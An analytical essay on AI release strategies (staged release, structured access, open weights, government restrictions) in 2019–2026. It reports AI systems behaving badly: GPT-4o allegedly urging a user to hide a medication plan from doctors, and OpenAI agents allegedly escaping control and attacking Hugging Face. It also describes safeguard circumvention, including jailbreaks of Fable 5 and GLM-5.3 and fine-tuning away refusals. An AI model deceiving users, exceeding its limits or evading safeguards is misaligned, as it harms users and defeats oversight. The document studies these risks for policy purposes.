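In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi of the Florida Institute of Technology objects to the whole approach. He argues that nobody would accept a drug company's proposal to deal with known safety problems by selling its product gradually. Drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent, and Mizrahi wants the same rule for AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

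Defenders can reply that drug companies also keep learning after approval. Mizrahi himself notes that researchers continue to study a drug in the wider population, partly to find long-term effects. A trial can also measure a drug against its stated purpose, but people use chatbots for things their makers never considered, so it's hard to see what a trial would have to prove before a general-purpose chatbot counted as "effective".

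These replies show that a drug-style trial could not settle everything in advance, but that doesn't mean users have consented. Users who read the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes know to check its answers, but not that the company has changed how the model responds to their moods and is waiting to see what happens. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance. Participants in the optional testing phase it promised afterwards would be more like Mizrahi's volunteers, provided they understood what they were joining.

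Users can't consent for anyone else, either. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a further hearing. His former girlfriend alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fuelled his delusions about her. Even a developer that carefully informs its users will not have asked people like her for consent.

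### Who pays for the lessons

Even with perfect consent, the harms and benefits would fall on different people. The developer gets the data and revenue, while someone the product has harmed gets, at best, the knowledge that it will be safer for the next person.

In a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan to take her off her medication without any doctor's approval and urged her to keep it from her doctors, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI's spokesman called her death heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she reportedly died. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the withdrawal protected later users and came too late for her.

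Most of the suits concern self-harm or delusions. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors that predated his use of it by years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

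The figure of 100 supports OpenAI's claim that a safeguard was working. It also suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued, which is a reason to ask whether the safeguard was the right one.

The courts have so far decided much less than the number of cases might suggest:

- In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve ChatGPT cases for joint handling, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). In the petition for this, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". The judge did not rule on that.
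- In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate case to continue, over a man who killed his mother and himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) makes clear that the ruling concerned the overlap with a case in the state courts.
- An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, got as far as a ruling that claims of defective design and failure to warn could proceed. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

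IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three new cases from October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026.

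The best defense of OpenAI is that users do benefit from what the company learns. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental-health conversations 65% to 80% less often, by its own measurements. Hundreds of millions of people also find ChatGPT useful, and a later release would have delayed that benefit. These points help to justify releasing a chatbot, but they don't explain why the people it harms should bear the losses alone. If the plaintiffs win, courts will make the developer pay for part of those losses, which would give it a stronger financial reason to find faults before launch.

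### Acting on what monitoring finds

A developer can detect a danger and still fail to prevent it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada for what a later lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account, but its owner opened a second one, which the company says it did not know about. In February 2026 she allegedly carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where five students and a teacher died.

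Victims and their families have sued. WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that department was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

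The monitoring worked eight months before the shooting, whoever is right about the meeting rooms. OpenAI's response then depended on its rules for contacting the police and its ability to recognise a returning user. More public use would not have improved either unless somebody at the company had learned from earlier cases.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much a developer is learning when they depend on its own account. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had acted thoroughly and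 transparently, and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the main laboratories face. These incidents happened in testing rather than public use, but if the allegation is correct, the public knew of at most about a third of them.

### How much evidence to demand

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company has made it harder to justify caution. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its decision to hold back GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Nolan reports that Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release, said none of the caution had rested on such a belief. He considered the launch an early case of iterative deployment because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one.

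His larger worry was about the burden of proof. He read the statement as implying that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and that the company should otherwise keep releasing. He called this mentality very dangerous for advanced systems. If developers can get convincing evidence of a danger only by releasing a model, and will hold a model back only when they have that evidence, the public will always be exposed to the danger before developers act on it.

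In OpenAI's defense, the same statement says that if a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company might restrict it to trusted users or keep it in controlled settings. OpenAI has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of private test results, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Its conduct in 2026 has been more cautious than the rule Brundage feared.

thezvi accepts iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also thinks hindsight has been unfair to the caution over GPT-2. Nobody knew at the time that the model would prove harmless, and the point of a gradual release was to find out while OpenAI could still turn the thing off. OpenAI had written in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It did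 not say how many serious incidents, or of what kind, would persuade it that the balance had shifted.

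## Release in stages and to selected users

A developer can combine private testing with public learning by releasing a system in stages, starting with a small group. This works only if the developer has decided whom to admit, what to watch for, and which results would make it continue, pause or return to an earlier stage.

### How stages work

The first users should be people who can describe a fault clearly and are unlikely to cause much harm, such as researchers or security staff who have signed a contract. According to Solaiman, the developer watches for malicious use and studies possible harms between stages. There is no standard interval, but she says serious research of this kind usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

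A developer can set a precise rule for opening the next stage. Suppose it expects a million conversations a day after a full launch and will accept at most one dangerous answer a day. It would need three million trial conversations without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident of meeting that standard, by the rule of thumb for rare failures. A trial group having 100,000 conversations a day would take a month to reach that number.

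After a bad result, the developer can return a hosted service to an earlier stage of release, but if it has made the model available for download, it can only withhold the next one.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continues whatever passage a user gives it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts on social media. It had trained the model in four sizes, and the larger ones wrote more coherently. The company therefore published the smallest first and took nine months to reach the largest (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

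| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

OpenAI also signed up four academic partners to study the model. Its standard agreement required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. Partners could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

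Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, they picked the most readable of GPT-2's continuations of a real New York Times article. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The rate was about 75% for the two larger models, statistically similar to the rate for the newspaper's own articles.

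Their second study, in October, was closer to how a propagandist might mass-produce stories, because they used 300 stories from each model without picking the best. They asked 200 people per model to rate how believable, accurate and clear a story was. The average score, out of 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away, and although several suspected fake news, none said they thought a machine had written the story.

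This is the most useful result of the release, because OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model and needed to know how much the largest model would add. It added little, at least for an average story on one subject, the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The largest model's best stories did score somewhat higher, and a propagandist could choose to publish only those.

OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger one reached about 95% on the largest. Even at that accuracy, most flagged articles would be human-written if machine-written ones were rare. If one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, then out of 10,000 articles it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

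People could also make the text harder to detect by training GPT-2 further on a particular kind of writing. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, detection accuracy fell to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions on the writings of four extremist movements and got text that mostly matched each ideology. GROVER, a detector built by other researchers, caught only a small percentage of it. But GROVER almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so a few flags on one account's posts would still have been a good reason to suspect it.

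OpenAI searched public forums for misuse and found people discussing it but no direct evidence that anyone had done it. They showed little technical understanding, and discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of its original announcement, so the warning in that announcement had probably given some people the idea. OpenAI admitted that it could not easily observe state-backed groups, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

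Meanwhile, others were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI conceded that it could no longer rely on secrecy, because it had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions.

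Some researchers thought large models should not be withheld at all. The team that built GROVER argued that releasing strong text generators helps people defend against them, because the best detector of a model's writing is the model itself. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this. RoBERTa, a model that cannot write passages of its own, detected generated text better than a version of GPT-2 of similar capacity.

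GPT-2's staged release showed that a developer could use the time between stages to collect evidence about the next stage, though it could not show that the stages had prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse over nine months, but it might have found just as little if it had published all four models in February, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

### Structured access

Holding back the larger models was also a crude way to prevent misuse. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at writing in general. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) does not count GPT-2 as an example of the approach it recommends, both for this reason and because anyone could modify the downloaded models.

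Under structured access, people can use a model but cannot get enough information to copy or alter it. Shevlane divides the necessary restrictions into two kinds. "Use controls" determine who may use the model and for what. They can be software, such as a filter, or a procedure, such as a check on each applicant. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop users from removing the use controls or building an unrestricted copy.

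He starts by distinguishing facts from instructions. A hospital can reveal some facts about a patient and keep others private. But instructions for building something useful and dangerous can't be safely released in part, because people who know enough to use them for good can also use them for harm. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who wanted to use the chatbot could find substitute code online, but without that code it didn't work at all.

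OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could make finer distinctions between uses. It generally allowed customers to extract keywords, banned spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts. Shevlane suggests that developers could also let approved researchers adapt a model or study its internal workings through a controlled service, which would recover some of what researchers lose when they can't download the model.

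One objection is that this gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it as they like but no say in how others use it. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who are legally allowed to make arrests. I think these points defeat the claim that open release automatically spreads power, but his first reply only works if outside bodies actually set the rules.

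### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which used structured access to give defenders a head start. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. Anthropic believed that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, so it gave up the revenue from a general release and gave access only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software.

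By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

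Fixing the flaws was harder, particularly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that it passed on unchecked at their request. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%.

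Timing partly explains that figure, since maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that weren't announced. But it acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

A patch does not protect users until they install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and the industry usually allows about 45 more days before publishing the details, so each flaw takes about two months to deal with after Anthropic reports it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That is enough time to deal with one flaw, but it may not be enough for a volunteer with a long queue of them.

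More time alone would not solve this. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. A better model was finding flaws in the open-source projects, which had too few people to deal with them.

### One model with two sets of limits

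On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

Fable 5 depends heavily on classifiers that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Because the classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who finds a small gap may therefore get only harmless help that was blocked as a precaution. The company worries much more about a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. It said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

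Releasing two versions gives the public most of the benefits of a new model without waiting until every ability is safe to share. The disadvantage is that a hospital's security team that asks the model to find flaws in a program will probably get the same refusal as a criminal making the same request, unless the developer has approved the team in advance.

### The US government's restrictions

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models before a wider release, Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

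Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

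The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow finding did not justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 made little difference to what attackers could do. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted access restored, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

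The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mainly objects that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model, so the developer has arguably exported nothing.

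Commerce's best reply would be that a rival can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use them to train a similar one, which is called distillation. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code. At least one customer sued over the order on 23 June.

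The controls lasted 18 days. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

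The administration dealt with OpenAI more informally. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners while the government worked out how to test new models. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and scheduled the public launch for 9 July, after technical testing (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

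OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, and a White House official told Axios that the company had not needed permission to launch. But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline, so refusing would have been risky.

### Deciding when to widen access

Outsiders could not have predicted most of these decisions from published rules. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities needed "highly robust safeguards" that it had yet to develop. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may well have been ready by then, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them and outsiders had helped to attack them for thousands of hours. But neither of its updates on Glasswing gave a measurable standard that anyone else could check.

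The government's selection process was no clearer. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said they sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, but could not share details of how the White House chose. The June executive order gave three agencies 60 days to set the level of cyber ability at which a model needs special attention. But McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the tests used to set that level are to be classified, so the public won't be able to check the results either.

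After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed judging how serious a jailbreak is by scoring how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same thing. With a shared scale like this, developers and governments could know in advance when to close a stage. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, because a low score lets the developer keep selling its product.

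### Choosing the first users

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, it chose ones whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing access this way is sensible, and people who never use Mythos benefit when a partner fixes software they depend on.

Releasing a model only to selected users still gives the chosen firms an advantage. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can improve their products with a model that smaller competitors can't buy. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, but about 200 had been accepted by June. The problem is worse when a government picks the customers without explaining how, because companies may suspect political favour even if there is none.

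Early users may also differ from later ones. Glasswing's partners could show Anthropic how well its model found flaws, but they had no reason to use it as criminals would. A developer that chooses its own testers may hear too little criticism, because testers who report unflattering results might lose access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Such a board could admit critics, small organisations and people with unusual uses for the system, and protect their access when they report embarrassing results.

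## Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot go back to a more restricted release, so it has to predict how strangers will use the model over the following years, including after they have modified it.

### What outsiders gain and the developer loses

A hospital with its own copy of the weights can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. It can also train the model further on medical material, and nobody else can change or discontinue its copy. A start-up that uses published weights saves the cost of building its own model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, calculated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time.

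Researchers need the weights to study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Some also need a model without safety filters. One group, for example, simulated how people behave online, including abusive posts that most closed models would have suppressed. Only the developer decides what a closed model may do, but anyone who has the weights, including criminals, can make that choice for themselves.

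Publishing a model's weights still leaves a lot about it undisclosed. Researchers also need the training data to find out whether the model exaggerates the biases in that data, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish it.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw the copies people have, so it loses most of the benefit of early release, which is learning from real use and fixing what goes wrong. Anyone with the weights and enough technical skill can also train away the model's safeguards. The developer keeps a little influence when people rent the model from a hosting company, because the host knows which model it is running and could agree to watch for misuse.

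### Marginal risk

Criminals committed fraud and broke into computers long before language models existed, so a list of crimes that a model could assist tells us little about whether to publish it. Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk instead, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. They assess it in six steps. Applied to the automated search for software flaws, the steps looked like this in February 2024:

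1. **Threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws to exploit.
2. **Existing risk.** Attackers already had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough.
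4. **What the model adds.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since a provider can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security team doing the same.
5. **How defences can respond.** Defenders can use the new models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
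6. **Assumptions.** Defenders keep getting the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that releasing model weights added little cybersecurity risk beyond what already existed. That was reasonable at the time, but it depended on the assumptions that the sixth step of the paper's risk framework asks analysts to state, and models have since become far better at hacking.

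They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 of them. But open image models let people with no special skill produce images of a particular person, and many run on a phone or laptop. Victims had already suffered clear harm. A fairly small model can therefore add more risk than a much more capable one if it makes a common abuse easier and the defences are poor.

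Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The baseline also moves, because every published model becomes one of the "existing tools" that developers compare the next one with. If developers publish only models that score at most 5% higher than the best open model, each release looks almost harmless, but after 15 releases the best open model could score about twice as high as the one they started with.

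A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections, and recommends explicit triggers for re-evaluating it. A new evaluation would give defenders useful warning, but the developer couldn't recall the published weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

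Attackers can modify a model once its weights are public, so how often the released version refuses dangerous requests is a poor measure of its risk. Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly that refusal rate. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model.

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build an open-weight model of this kind from scratch. They made a version of the model that almost never refused requests, then trained it further on either biology or hacking. They compared the results with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High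 level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

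The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test and failed every attack on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. It managed its time badly and abandoned promising approaches too soon, which are general weaknesses that training on hacking doesn't fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code at home could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

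According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the modified model did not reach the High capability threshold, and OpenAI published the weights.

The study improves on counting refusals because it tests the model that an attacker would have. Its comparison with other open models was also cautious, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. It is less certain that they found the model's limits. Their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model fairly simple tools, and someone can connect the 2025 weights to much better ones in 2027.

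The reassuring result on hacking applies only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues attributed its failures largely to poor persistence and planning, abilities that developers have since worked hard to improve. The researchers warned that even small open models might one day reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can train away a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering such material out of the initial training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The idea is plausible because an attacker would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, rather than just remove a refusal to recover an ability the model already had.

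OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had its biology data halved. After training both models not to refuse requests, they found no substantial difference in biology performance. This is evidence against halving the data, since a model can still learn a great deal from the remaining half, but more thorough filtering might still work.

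Even thorough filtering wouldn't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document or a search tool to find one. Filtering also works better for knowledge than for skills. A developer can remove papers about a particular pathogen, but a model that is good at finding mistakes in code will also find ones that attackers can exploit. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, says that the hacking skills of its GLM-5.3 appeared as it trained the model for longer and more varied software work, according to KrASIA. If that fully explains those skills, there was no dangerous document to filter out. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks.

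### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes that before publishing weights, developers ask whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" it will enter is ready.

The first question covers what the model can do, how easily people can use it and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. Thinking Machines tested Inkling on dangerous knowledge and skills, on ordinary misuse, and on harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. It included harmless requests that resembled harmful ones to check whether the model would wrongly refuse them. Four outside organisations also tested the model, one focusing on vulnerable users and another on signs of scheming or sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to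 look for worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

That conclusion is only as reassuring as the models used for comparison. In Thinking Machines' internal tests, Inkling's results were "in line with other open-weight models", and the UK AI Security Institute has found that the safeguards on some of those models are easy to overcome. Thinking Machines says it is not sufficient for a model to avoid advancing the frontier of dangerous capabilities, and it also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use.

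A model that is too dangerous to publish today might be safe to publish next year if organisations have patched their systems and can detect attacks by then. Thinking Machines would therefore widen access in stages, through a monitored service, fine-tuning on its own servers and special access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights once the evidence supported it.

Nobody knows how to measure defenders' readiness. Thinking Machines gives no threshold for how many systems they must have patched. It didn't need one for Inkling, because it based that decision mainly on marginal risk. Measuring readiness will matter much more for a model that is more capable than every open rival.

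### The open letter of July 2026

The State of AI reports that parts of the Trump administration were looking that summer at ways to restrict Americans' access to advanced Chinese open-weight models, after Moonshot AI announced a strong one called Kimi K3. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August. OpenAI had joined by then, but Anthropic was not on the list.

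Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI in any case and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone.

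The argument that published weights help defenders has some merit. A small company outside Anthropic's Project Glasswing can download an open model without asking anyone. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it that July. A defender running its own copy can also keep the evidence of a break-in on its own machines.

Most of the signatories stood to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all buy from five providers. Microsoft hosts both open and closed models on its cloud, and many of the smaller companies build products on models that others paid to train. The non-profit signatories, such as the Linux Foundation, don't have the same commercial stake. OpenAI's support is harder to explain by self-interest, because the company earns most of its money from closed models.

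### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Within weeks of the letter, on 14 August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. In the meantime, it strengthened the model's controls and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that both sides of the debate could find support in this. Z.ai treated the danger as real, but its restriction was temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic required lasting registration for their most capable security models.

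Two weeks was also very short. In Project Glasswing, patching a single serious flaw took two weeks on average, not counting the time users needed to install the patch.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test that uses flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce that gap of 1.5 percentage points. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) reports that on another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks,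 Mythos in 6% and Kimi K3 in none.

The larger difference was in the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. After the researchers modified its weights, it refused only 6% of such requests and could still do most of its ordinary work.

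Anthropic sells closed models and was considering a stock-market listing, so it had an interest in making GLM-5.3, a cheap open rival, look dangerous. Z.ai also stood to gain from that finding, since it advertised the model's security skills. We should give more weight to people who were selling neither company's models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security research firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once and refused none. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

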